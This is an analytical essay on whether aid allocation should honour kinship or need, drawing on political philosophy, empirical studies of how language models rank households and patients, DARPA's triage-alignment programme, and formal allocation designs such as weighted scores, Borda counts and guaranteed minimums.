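Deference can harm some members of the group as well as outsiders. Philosophers call these members "minorities within minorities". In her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Susan Moller Okin argued that people who defend special rights for minority cultures tend to treat each culture as a single unit and overlook differences of power inside it. Many of a culture's most important rules concern marriage, housework and the control of property, and these rules weigh most heavily on women and girls. If a government negotiates only with the group's leaders, who are mostly older men, it gives them more power over everyone else. Okin wanted women to take a full part in such negotiations, especially young women, since older women may have a stake in enforcing the rules.

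Okin had earlier made a similar complaint about John Rawls's liberal theory of justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she objected that it took families for granted and dealt with relations between heads of households, although food, work and violence are also matters of justice inside a household. Aid agencies that rank households are open to the same objection, because B1 can receive its full 50 units while a daughter-in-law in that household still eats last.

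Okin's critics replied that she judged minority cultures by their worst practices and took too little notice of women who valued those cultures. Kinship sharing gives the critics some support. In a hunger court, a South Sudanese widow won a milking cow from a general by invoking her clan's norms, and an agency that ignored those norms might have given her nothing.

A common liberal answer to these worries is that members can leave. Chandran Kukathas, for example, would let cultural groups run their own affairs with little interference as long as people are free to go. That freedom doesn't help much in a food shortage, because a young woman who leaves the lineage that feeds her ends up in the same position as D1.

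In her 2001 book *Multicultural Jurisdictions*, Ayelet Shachar proposed dividing authority between a group and the state so that members would not have to choose between leaving the group and putting up with its rules. Neither authority would have a monopoly over any area of life. In a divorce, a religious community might decide whether the couple is still married while the state decides who gets the house. If one authority fails a member, she can take that part of the dispute to the other. Shachar hoped that both authorities would treat members better if members could turn to the other.

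Shachar's scheme needs adjusting for food aid. She was willing to leave membership largely to the group, since membership defines the group. With an aid list, membership is the dangerous part to leave to the group, because it can determine who eats. An agency that borrowed her idea would itself decide who counts, and give residents more say once everyone has enough to survive.

### Could the person left out accept the rule?

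The contractualist T. M. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it breaks any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced general agreement". To apply this test to a local norm, an agency can state the norm as a general rule, find the person who does worst under it, and compare that person's complaint with the complaints others would have under the alternatives. Because the agreement must be unforced, a camp resident saying she is content with the owner's cut isn't enough if the owner can evict her.

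| Local rule | Who does worst | Could they reasonably accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| People feed relatives first from their own stores | Someone with no relatives | Yes, if pooled aid reaches them |
| Everyone gets an equal ration where nearly all are equally poor | Someone slightly hungrier than the rest | Usually, since a bad ranking could leave them with nothing |
| Neighbours rank widows as poorer than their consumption implies | A family that narrowly misses the list | Yes, if the family would get the same consideration after a death |
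| Elders divide pooled aid among their own lineages | D1 and D2 | No |

D1 and D2 can reject the elders' rule because it leaves them hungry while households with a surplus get more. Under the lottery, A2 could complain only that it missed an addition to its surplus, which is trivial compared with going hungry.

Scanlon's test is harder to pass for the rule that relies on A1's relatives. That rule leaves fewer households short on average than the lottery, but the test is applied to individuals, and the rule puts all the risk on A1. If the largest individual risk is decisive, A1 can reasonably object unless its relatives are more than 75% likely to share, which would put its risk below the 25% that D1 and D2 each face under the lottery.

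Barry, who used Scanlon's test, allowed people's controversial beliefs about the good life to influence how they vote but not the design of the constitution, according to *Liberty, neutrality, equity* in Times Higher Education. By analogy, residents could vote on whether a widow should come before a large family, but not on whether D1 and D2 count.

The obvious objection is that the test assumes what it is supposed to prove, because it lets everyone object and gives a stranger's objection the same standing as a nephew's. An elder who believes that strangers have no claim on his people will ask why D1 should have a say at all. Critics have long suspected contractualists of hiding their own values in procedures that look neutral, and Thomas Nagel made this complaint about Rawls.

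Amartya Sen's distinction between closed and open impartiality shows how much depends on the assumption. Closed impartiality is fairness within a fixed group, while open impartiality also considers the views of people outside it. Suppose wiser elders gave A1 and B1 50 units each and stored the last 50 for emergencies. None of their eight households would go short or have much to complain about. The elders would have done very well by the standard of closed impartiality, even though D1 and D2 would still be at 10 units.

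A defender of the test can say that it assumes less than Godwin did, because it counts everyone's objection when people choose the rules but allows rules that let A2 feed A1 first. It does assume less, but it still assumes that everyone's objection counts. Barry tried to support this assumption with scepticism, arguing that nobody can be certain enough of their own view of the good life to impose it on people who reject it. His critics answered that scepticism is itself controversial. Barry replied that the issue was whether anyone could reasonably reject scepticism, which relies on the test again.

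Asking the elder how he would feel if he were the one displaced may not help either. He may sincerely answer that he would expect nothing from strangers. His view would then be consistent, and an agency would have no argument from premises he already accepts that must change his mind. It can still decline to apply his rule to food that it raised on behalf of everyone who was hungry.

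## How AI models weigh ties against need

A caseworker who asks a language model to rank ten households for aid will get a ranking even if nobody has told the model whether family ties should count. Training leaves each model with tendencies that nobody at the agency chose. Researchers can find these tendencies only by giving the model many cases and recording its answers. So far, models usually give the impartial answer when a personal tie conflicts with a general rule. But their rankings can be unstable, and developers can set a model to favour its user's own group.

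### Loyalty, rule-breaking and nepotism

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime. The crimes were assault, burglary and fraud, each at four levels of severity. The culprit was a stranger to the witness, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Each prompt ended with one of three questions: is it right to report it, do people report it, or do you report it?

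Every model nearly always answered that reporting the culprit was right, but predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was close to them. The models' answers about what they would do themselves were nearer to what they called right than to what they predicted people would do. When a witness's best friend had burgled a house, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right but predicted that people would keep quiet out of loyalty.

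The paper treats this gap as an inconsistency that could lead to insensitive advice, but it isn't contradictory to expect most people to shield a brother and still think they shouldn't. Closeness also had some effect on all three answers, since every model reported relatives less often than strangers. The prompt's wording may have weakened that effect. It made the culprit a relative of the witness but then asked what "you" would do, so a model could answer as an outsider with no brother to protect. This makes the study a poorer test of loyalty, but it puts the model in much the same position as an aid distributor, who isn't related to the people on the list.

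Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how far closeness moves a model. One of their scenarios involves hostages who can be saved only by killing a gang's leader, and a second version can make the hostages "your family". The shift is

probability of breaking the rule for family − probability of breaking it for strangers.

Sauter and Schirmer tested whether 22 models became more likely to break a rule when family was involved, when the scenario spelled out the benefits of breaking it, or when it described the victims' suffering vividly. A model that kills the leader in 20% of runs for strangers and 30% for family has a shift of 0.10. Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 0.05 to 0.15. On average, they responded most to the benefits and least to family ties. The 132 people in a comparison survey did the opposite,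 shifting by 0.122 for family and 0.083 for benefits.

A model can follow the general rule most of the time and still favor family slightly. How strictly a model kept to the rules in the basic scenarios didn't predict how much it would favor family. An agency that tested a model only on strangers would learn little about how it treats relatives.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked six models in nine languages to rate how acceptable the actions in short stories were, from 1 to 5, then measured how much each story's average rating varied between languages. Among the stories that left the state of local institutions unclear, two that set kinship against merit varied least, with standard deviations of 0.040 and 0.047. The most variable story had a standard deviation of 0.341.

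Powdthavee suggests that nepotism triggers intuitions that are stable across cultures. Developers may also train models to give similar answers in every language, in which case the uniformity shows little about what speakers of those languages think. A single rating can also hide a distinction that matters locally, such as the one South Sudanese interviewees drew between a man's own grain and public goods.

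None of these are allocation tasks. In the hostage scenario, nobody else is competing for the rescue, so saving your family doesn't take a place from a stranger in greater need. A model's ratings of actions may also be a poor guide to how it divides something scarce.

### Ranking homeless households

The studies closest to aid work use records from homelessness services in St Louis, where long-term housing is scarce. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used 1,584 households' answers to official questionnaires. They showed two small models a random 40% of the possible pairs of households within each group, asked which household in each pair should get the housing, and combined each model's choices into a full ranking. They then repeated the procedure. The table shows how closely each model's two rankings agreed, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

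| Group | Households | Llama, run 1 against run 2 | DeepSeek, run 1 against run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A household's place in the queue depended heavily on which run the agency used, and conflicting rankings can't all be right. The rankings also barely correlated with the city's official vulnerability scores (between −0.20 and 0.22), but that doesn't prove them wrong. Critics say the main questionnaire is biased, and it helped to predict who received intensive help only among single adults.

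Pokharel and colleagues also looked for the answers that most influenced each ranking. DeepSeek ranked the same families twice. Living in a relative's house, a sign of family support, influenced one ranking more than any other answer did, but it wasn't among the top five influences on the other.

Larger models did better on a simpler task. Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models ten published pairs of households and asked which household should get long-term housing and which a shelter bed. The models mostly made the same choice when asked again about the same pair, but they followed no clear principle from one pair to another. Lay people had behaved similarly in an earlier experiment. When the models saw only a prediction of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, all but GPT-3.5 tended to choose the household at lower risk, although US homelessness services are supposed to put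 the most vulnerable first.

In a follow-up, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separated two kinds of consistency. A model can contradict itself within one run by putting A1 before B1, B1 before D1 and D1 before A1. No ranking can satisfy all three choices. The researchers count these circles and compare them with the largest number possible:

consistency = 1 − (circles found ÷ most circles possible).

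Four households can form at most two circles. If the model makes the circle above and puts D2 last every time, it scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. In a large group, a model that chose by coin toss would score close to 0. The second kind of consistency is whether separate runs produce the same final ranking.

The team tested three small models on the St Louis records and on hospital emergency patients. Llama made the fewest circles in all four sets of data. Qwen's final rankings were the most stable in all four, even though it made the most circles in three of them. More comparisons per household made rankings more stable but didn't reduce the share of circles, so some of the instability in the first study probably came from comparing too few pairs.

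Neither measure can detect a steady bias, as Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge. A model that always put lineage A first and ranked everyone else in a fixed order would score perfectly on both.

The researchers used small models for the rankings because the records were confidential and had to stay on their own computers. These figures may not apply to the much stronger models now available, but an agency with sensitive registration data might face the same restriction.

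A model can also rank the same cases differently depending on how many it sees at once. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026), researchers had six models rank ten medical complaints. Qwen placed a hand injury above a ringing ear, but when it had to choose between those two, it picked the ear in 199 of 200 runs. A caseworker who pastes in a whole list could get a different order from one who asks about two families at a time.

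### Kidneys, blame and fair shares

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how nine AI models and people weigh facts about patients when deciding who should get a transplant. In the first experiment, each model made 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney, and repeated the set 60 times. The patients differed in age, how much alcohol they drank, and how many family members depended on them.

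Models mostly agreed with people in preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they disagreed about dependants. When nothing else differed, most people chose the patient with more dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models agreed with people in that case, but not when the patients also differed in age or drinking. The dependants are the patient's family, not the decision-maker's, so the experiment tests the preference for parents that the Seattle dialysis committees applied, not favouritism towards one's own kin.

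Answers also varied more between people than within a single model. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of a model's. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in nearly every scenario and the models hardly ever did.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found almost the reverse in a case where two patients needed a kidney and differed only in that Patient B had once smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to Patient A, who had done none of these. The new study tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without an extended reasoning mode. Models chose Patient A 9.4% of the time with reasoning on and 24.7% with it off. They mostly chose to pick the recipient at random.

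In a companion scenario, the models rated patients like Patient B as responsible for their habits as people did, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale against 4.42. But they rated acting on that judgement as much more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with people's 3.9. Hosseini and colleagues think the models randomised here, but not in the earlier kidney study, because the patients were otherwise identical and the models gave no weight to the one remaining difference. Rewording the random option as a coin flip didn't change the result.

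On this point the models are closer to professional triage rules than to public opinion, and disagreeing with most people doesn't make them wrong. Protocols such as Pittsburgh's also choose at random between patients with equal priority.

The four destitute households resemble this second kidney case, since the households are equally needy and differ mainly in their ties. If models treat kinship as they treat blame, they will draw lots, as the kin-blind agency did. That is a guess, because a model might treat blame as a reason to punish someone and kinship as a reason to help.

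*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tests how models judge a share they receive. The model plays one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure and decides whether its share is acceptable. In one example, the pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and its share at $73, which is more than a quarter. The models agreed with people in 55% to 67% of cases. They were usually stricter than people, and the strongest reasoning models tended to reject a share unless no pirate would have preferred another's.

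Han and colleagues also replaced the pirates with siblings or refugees, and the treasure with disaster-relief supplies. These changes had little systematic effect, and the models did not become generally more accepting when the others were family. Most models never agreed to a swap that made themselves worse off to help someone else, although a substantial number of people did. A relative who gives away grain makes that kind of sacrifice. But the experiment left out need, so it doesn't show how a model would treat a hungry sibling.

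### Testing kin priority directly

None of these studies asks a model to divide relief between a distributor's relatives and strangers in equal or greater need. The ten households suggest how a researcher could do it. The model would get the same figures each time and have to choose three of A1, B1, D1 and D2, while the researcher changed one sentence:

- The registrar belongs to lineage A.
- A1 has five relatives with 20 spare units each, and they usually share.
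- The elders want the two lineages served before anyone else.

An impartial model should ignore the first sentence. The second could justify moving A1 down the list, because it is evidence about whether A1 will eat. A model that moved A1 up in both cases would be favouring kin. One that never moved A1 would be ignoring evidence about need. The third sentence tests the model's deference.

The researcher would also have to swap the names, shuffle the order of the households, repeat every version many times, and try both pairs and full lists. Otherwise an apparent preference for relatives might just be a preference for whichever household was listed first.

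### Instructions, training and internal settings

A model's default behaviour depends partly on what its instructions leave out. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini recognised only 42% of medical emergencies in one set of cases, while wrongly sending 8% of the other patients for emergency care. In aid targeting, the missed emergencies would be called exclusion errors and the unnecessary referrals inclusion errors. When instructions plainly stated which error was worse, capable models shifted towards avoiding it.

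An instruction can also change which facts about a person a model considers. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of triage scenarios labelled with attributes of human decision-makers, such as attachment to protocol, aversion to risk and fairness. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. A small model chose to treat the thief first by default, but chose the other patient when instructed to give weight to moral merit.

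In *DecisionFlow* (2025), an instruction for a high level of fairness calls for "prioritizing objective need rather than subjective affiliation or emotional attachment". That is close to the humanitarian rule. A developer could just as easily write an instruction to put affiliation or attachment ahead of need.

Developers can also adjust the model itself. Sauter and Schirmer found a pattern in models' internal calculations associated with sensitivity to context. Strengthening the pattern made a model respond more to context, and weakening it had the opposite effect. They suggest reducing this sensitivity in a legal AI system and increasing it in a personal assistant. An AI that distributes aid seems closer to the legal system.

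Another method is to train the model further on human decisions. Dickerson and colleagues used 3,960 kidney choices made by 132 people, then tested the models on choices held back from the training. A Qwen model had the best result, rising from 58% agreement with people to 77%. A decision tree, a much simpler program that works through a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78% on the same data. An agency that wanted to copy people's choices based on three known facts could use the tree and show everyone how it worked.

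Training was less successful at teaching the models when to choose the coin flip. They began to choose it, but more than 60% of the time they did so, people had made a definite choice. When Han and colleagues trained two models on answers about fair shares, one improved mainly by copying the most common answer and the other got much worse on some questions.

### DARPA's In the Moment programme

The US military has gone furthest in matching a system to a particular person's priorities. In March 2022, its research agency, DARPA, announced In the Moment, a programme to measure how closely algorithms match trusted human decision-makers (DARPA, 2022). Experienced medics disagree about hard battlefield cases, so DARPA didn't want to train systems on a single right answer. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the numerical alignment score the agency wanted, which could help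 people decide when to trust an algorithm.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, list four attributes that the programme measured:

- Merit focus: how far someone gives priority according to patients' moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus: how far someone gives priority to patients associated with their own military unit.
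- Personal safety: how far someone puts their own safety first when treating patients in danger.
- Search or stay: how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

Of these, affiliation focus is closest to kin priority. In both, the decision-maker favours members of their own group, whether that group is a unit or a family.

In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) built profiles of people from psychological tests and short triage scenarios, each designed to bring out one attribute. They estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 scenarios per person. They used fewer, and turned the answers into a probability distribution that shows what a person usually does and how much that varies.

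*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) describes one way of matching a system to a profile, developed by the software company Kitware. A language model receives a definition of the attribute and a few scored examples, then rates each option from 0 to 100. Ordinary code, not the model, then picks the option whose rating is closest to the person's target. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) points out that the ratings need calculating only once, after which the code can match them to anybody's target.

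Adams and colleagues give an example of ingroup bias, an attribute they define much as McVay and colleagues define affiliation focus. An army medic has two patients. Patient A is a soldier from the medic's own unit with substantial internal injuries, and Patient B is an enemy with a severe thigh wound. The rules of engagement require the medic to treat Americans and non-Americans neutrally. The model rates treating A at 100 and treating B at 0. The first row below is their example, and the others apply the same arithmetic to different medics.

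| Medic's target | Distance from A (100) | Distance from B (0) | Patient treated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 90 | A |
| 55 | 45 | 55 | A |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | B |

Without a target, the model chose B and cited the rules of engagement. With the target of 90, it chose A because of his closer affiliation. A doctor might also have chosen A for the internal injuries, but the code did not account for how badly either patient was hurt. If the system put A first only because of his unit, it would breach the law-of-war rule that allows priority only on medical grounds.

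In the middle row, a medic with a target of 55 leans only slightly towards their own unit, yet the system would choose the medic's own soldier every time the options scored 100 and 0. A profile expressed as a probability distribution could avoid this if the system used it to vary its choices, as Cohn and colleagues suggest. The enemy soldier would then sometimes be treated first, but his chance would still depend on which medic the system copied.

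Adams and colleagues report that the method matched targets 31% better on average than a model without a target. McVay and colleagues, using different language models, found better matching on all four attributes they tested and on several combinations of them.

The researchers then tested whether medics preferred a system that matched them. They recruited 75 people, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and reported results for 64. Each participant completed the assessment, reviewed decisions by systems that matched their profile to different degrees, and rated how much they trusted each system. When participants had to choose between delegating to the matched system and the standard one, they chose the matched system 85% of the time.

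The 85% comes from profiles that combined several attributes, so it doesn't show how much affiliation mattered. It also doesn't show that medics want a system that favours their own unit, because a medic who ignored affiliation would have been matched with a system that ignored it too. The correlation between matching and trust was fairly weak, at about 0.2, so medics may have preferred the matched system without trusting it much more.

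British researchers ran a similar trial at two military bases in October 2025, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 announcement by Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory. One question was whether a medic would put someone from a similar military background first when the injuries were comparable. Participants reviewed another "medic's" decisions and learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. The announcement does not include results.

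In the Moment has since moved on to cybersecurity. The goal of this second phase is to raise the preference for matched systems from 60% to 85%, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) suggests using the method in healthcare and emergency response. Cohn and colleagues list humanitarian assistance and disaster relief among the military tasks it might suit.

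### The people who delegate and the people who wait

The programme measured the trust of the people handing over the decision, but did not ask wounded enemy soldiers which system they would prefer. A commander might reasonably care whether medics will use the software, since it can't save anyone if they don't. That is a reason to check that medics accept a fair rule, but not to let each medic's loyalties set the rule.

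Suppose a food aid agency matched its software to the preferences of a chief who strongly favours lineage A. He would probably trust the software, and it would be judged a success in a trial in which only he was asked, but D1 and D2 would have good reason not to trust it.

Experiments suggest that people like those with power over them to be impartial. In *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) tested nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants had more trust in leaders who wanted to help everyone equally, for example by sending scarce medicine wherever it was needed most instead of keeping it for their own citizens. They had less trust in leaders who were willing to harm some people to save more. The same person might therefore welcome an aid rule that gives no priority to the distributor's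 relatives but dislike one that puts all the risk on A1 to reduce the number of hungry households overall.

People may not give a machine the same trust. Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies with about 2,600 participants for *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*. People trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, and trusted both less when the advice was utilitarian, meaning it aimed at the best total outcome. Even participants who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with the AI more often in future than with a human adviser.

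Neither experiment was about people waiting for food. The closest evidence from recipients comes from the trials of targeting methods in Indonesia and Niger, where villagers' opinions of formulas differed.

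## Ways for designers to settle or disclose the choice

Designers of aid software have to decide how it treats family ties, even if they only decide to leave them out. They can make the whole decision themselves, leave part of it to the community, or have a person judge each case. The table compares five designs, each written as a short rule. *F* is a minimum amount of food, and each of the ten households needs 60.

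| Design | Rule | Fixed in advance | Who decides the rest | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One impartial rule | Largest shortfall first, with lots for ties | Everything | Nobody | The agency misjudges shortfalls, or recipients undo its list |
| Community weights | Highest score first, where score = w₁ × shortfall + w₂ × dependants + … | The facts that may carry a weight | Residents choose the weights | A majority outvotes a minority |
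| Division between groups | Group's aid = 60 × its households − the food they hold (never below 0) | Each group's total | Each group shares in its own way | Some people belong to no group, or get nothing from their own |
| Guaranteed minimum | Household's aid = *F* − the food it holds (never below 0), plus any local share | The minimum | Residents divide what is left | The budget covers only a very low minimum |
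| Reviewed list | Software orders the households, and a person approves or changes each place | The order in which cases come up | The reviewer | The reviewer approves everything, or favours friends |

An agency can combine these designs, for example by having someone review a list produced using community weights. It can treat neighbours' opinions as evidence of need under any of the designs, but only community weights, group division and the guaranteed minimum give residents any collective authority over the result.

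A single impartial rule is the easiest to explain and check, and it can still take relatives into account. The kin-aware list left A1 to its relatives, but it applied the same rule to everybody and counted relatives' food as evidence about need. A rule becomes partial when it treats lineage membership as a reason in itself.

Community weights can have that effect. Suppose residents agree on

score = shortfall + *w* × (1 for a household in a local lineage, 0 for any other).

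D1 is 50 units short and scores 50. A2 has no shortfall, so it scores *w*. Any *w* above 50 therefore puts A2, which has food to spare, ahead of D1. The agency could instead use lineage membership only to break ties. But with four equally destitute households and aid for three, A1 and B1 would always get aid, and D1 and D2 would draw lots for the last place, reducing each one's chance of aid from 75% to 50%.

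### When a lineage pools its aid

Suppose a lineage has *n* households that together hold *S* units, and the agency gives them *T* units in total. If they put all their food in one store and share it equally, each household ends up with

(*S* + *T*) ÷ *n*.

Lineage B holds 80 units, which its two households, B1 and B2, share equally. If the lineage receives 50 more, each household ends up with (80 + 50) ÷ 2 = 65, whether the agency gave the food to B1, to B2 or half to each. Only the lineage's total affects what each household gets, so any effort the agency spent ranking B1 against B2 was wasted. Choosing between B1 and D2 still matters a great deal, because lineage B doesn't share with D2.

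The list also stops mattering if relatives pool only the aid and keep their own stores, but the hungry do worse. B1 and B2 each get 25 units, which leaves B1 with 35 and B2 with 95. An agency that sees people dividing their rations can't conclude that everyone has enough. Most real sharing is only partial, so a household list keeps some of its effect.

Under group division, the agency sets each group's total and lets the group divide it among its members. The result depends on how the agency measures a group's need. In the table, the agency reduces all claims by the same proportion if they add up to more than its 150 units, treats D1 and D2 as groups of one, and assumes that each lineage pools all its food.

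| Measure of a group's need | Lineage A gets | Lineage B gets | D1 and D2 get | Households below 60 after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of households | 90 | 30 | 15 each | 4 |
| Sum of its households' shortfalls | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 each | 4 |
| What it lacks after pooling | 0 | 40 | 50 each | 0 |

The last measure feeds everyone with 10 units left over. If the agency gives those 10 to B1 along with the lineage's 40, it reproduces the kin-aware list, including its reliance on A1's relatives. D1 and D2 do well only because the agency counted them as groups. If it had divided the aid only between lineages, they would have had no group through which to claim a share.

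### What a minimum does for D1, D2 and A1

For any minimum between 10 and 60 units, four of the ten households need topping up, so the guarantee costs

4 × (*F* − 10).

With 150 units, the agency can set a minimum as high as 47.5, but a minimum that high leaves residents nothing to decide. A minimum of 40 uses 120 units and leaves 30 for residents to divide.

That minimum raises D1 and D2 from the 10 units they were left with under the elders' split to 40, even if the elders then give the other 30 units to their own lineages. It also raises A1 to 40 if its relatives refuse to share. But a household needs more than 40 units to survive, so D1 and D2 still depend on the elders' goodwill for the rest.

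The guarantee for A1 uses 30 units that A1 may not need. The agency could hold them back until it knows whether A1's relatives have fed A1. Suppose it first brings B1, D1 and D2 up to 40, which takes 90 units, and keeps the other 60. If A1's relatives feed it and B2 gives B1 its 10 spare units, B1 needs 10 more and D1 and D2 need 20 each. That comes to 50 units, so everybody has enough. If the relatives refuse, A1 gets its 30 units and the agency has 30 left for the other three. Under this plan, the elders have at most 10 units to divide, and the agency has to visit A1 within days.

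Where households differ in size, the agency should set the minimum per person, or a family of eight will get no more than a family of two. Even then, the agency can't be sure that a daughter-in-law who eats last will get her share.

### Turning preferences into weights

Most people can't say how much weight they give to dependants compared with hunger, so researchers usually ask them to choose between pairs of cases and look for the weights that best reproduce their choices.

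Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, for exchanges where patients whose willing donors are incompatible swap donors with one another. They first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient ought to count. The most popular answers were age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health. Eighteen people wanted dependants to count and five did not, but the researchers used only the top three answers, so dependants got no weight. Choosing which facts people may weigh therefore settles part of the decision in advance.

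Another 289 people then judged all 28 pairs that can be made from eight invented patients. The researchers gave each patient a score *p* so that

chance of choosing patient *i* over patient *j* = *pᵢ* ÷ (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*).

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1. A similar patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that people would choose the healthy patient 81% of the time (1 ÷ 1.236).

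The algorithm used these scores only to break ties between solutions that achieved the largest possible number of transplants. In simulations, the ordinary algorithm matched about 62% of each kind of patient, while the new one matched the most favoured kind nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference occurred among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Tie-breaking by lineage would similarly harm D1 and D2 most, since they have the fewest alternatives. Freedman and colleagues advised against using their weights in a real exchange without involving patients, donors and doctors.

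In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) went further and let the people who run 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh food charity, design its algorithm. The charity sends surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Over a year, staff, donors, volunteers and employees of the recipient organisations helped build 23 models, one for each participant. Each person answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, and many also wrote their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who finished, ten preferred the model trained on their answers and five preferred the rule they had written.

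When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients and the software combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With *m* recipients, a model's first choice gets *m* − 1 points, the next gets *m* − 2, and the last gets none. Participants thought that some groups should count for more, so staff received 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15% of the vote.

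Lee and colleagues simulated the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It sent food to areas with a median poverty rate of 21.6%, compared with 18.3% for the human dispatchers, and shortened the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The result is promising, but the simulation measured neighbourhood poverty, not whether hungry people ate.

The people who ate the food had no vote because, the researchers explain, they generally knew nothing about how it reached them and the charity had no contact details for them. Employees of the recipient organisations represented them. That may work in a Pittsburgh food pantry, but in a displacement camp it could mean a gatekeeper voting on behalf of D1.

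The weights also depend on how researchers ask for them. One staff member favoured poverty and income when she wrote a rule, but travel time when she compared pairs, because comparing them made her think about daily operations. An elder might similarly endorse "the hungriest first" as a rule and then choose his nephew in every comparison. An agency should use both methods and discuss any differences with the person before it sets a weight.

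*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a paper about assigning pupils to schools, says individual preferences are a useful signal but warns that methods based on them may hinder distributive justice. It calls for forms of participation that let people express more. If researchers ask a resident to choose between B1 and D1, the resident can't answer that the agency should feed both, or that the landowner should give up some of his grain. Meetings can at least let people suggest such alternatives.

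### Averages that nobody holds

Suppose half of the people surveyed want households with local relatives to come first, because they belong to the community. The other half want households without relatives to come first, because nobody else will feed them. In the scoring formula above, the first half would set *w* at +20 and the second half at −20. The average is zero, so kinship would not affect the score, although everybody surveyed thinks it matters. A model trained on their pooled choices would give the same result, since people would choose A1 over D1 half the time.

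Nowak gives this as a reason not to fit a single set of weights to many cultures. When people's choices depend on circumstances that a model doesn't observe, the standard method of learning from pairwise choices amounts to a Borda count across those circumstances. The winner can be an option that harms a minority, or a rule that nobody holds. An average may still be an acceptable compromise, but designers shouldn't present it as the judgement of the cultures it combines.

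Another weakness of Borda counts is that adding or removing one option can change how two others rank against each other, so registering one more household on an aid list could change the order of two others. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one voter ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. Option *b* wins with 3 points, *a* gets 2 and *c* gets 1. If *c* is removed, *a* and *b* tie with 1 point each, although neither voter has changed their mind about them.

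*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) describes a matching program that preserves disagreement instead of averaging it. The program estimates how widely people's weights vary and draws a new set from that range whenever a patient and donor join the exchange. In simulations, this satisfied the sampled preferences better, on average, than a single set of weights did, without reducing the number of transplants. If aid were allocated this way, about 30% of the draws would reflect a view held by 30% of residents. This is fairer to minority opinions but doesn't necessarily protect minority groups. If 70% of residents want to exclude strangers, for example, D1 would lose about 70% of the draws.

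### AllotNet's choice model and its queue

AllotNet, the planner that Nowak described in November 2026, handles disagreement by keeping eight sets of weights, which he calls experts. A small network, the gate, looks at facts about the participant, such as language, country and assigned role, and estimates how much of each expert to use. For each option the model calculates

utility = share 1 × expert 1's score + … + share 8 × expert 8's score + a small correction,

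and then

chance of choosing an option = *e*^(its utility) ÷ the sum of *e*^(utility) over all the options.

If one of two options has a utility of 1 and the other has 0, the model predicts that the participant will choose the first 73% of the time (2.72 ÷ 3.72). An auditor can read the experts' weights directly because they fill a single table of 120 numbers.

The model also learns how far people favour beneficiaries similar to themselves. Nowak switches that preference off for operational decisions, in a setting he calls clean mode. He argues that a model has to detect a bias before anyone can prove they have removed it. This resolves much of the tension between reflecting the judgement of many cultures and avoiding favouritism, but the designer decides how. If most participants favoured their own group, AllotNet would record that preference and leave it out of the ranking. There are good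 reasons for that choice, and an agency using the system should disclose that it is a choice.

Nowak did all the training on synthetic data. The program that generated the data scored options in the same linear way as AllotNet and contained eight types of person to match its eight experts, so the test favoured AllotNet. Twelve real people tried the questionnaire before launch, and Nowak excludes their answers. He expects the real study to be far too small for the full model, which he plans to compare with a simpler statistical method.

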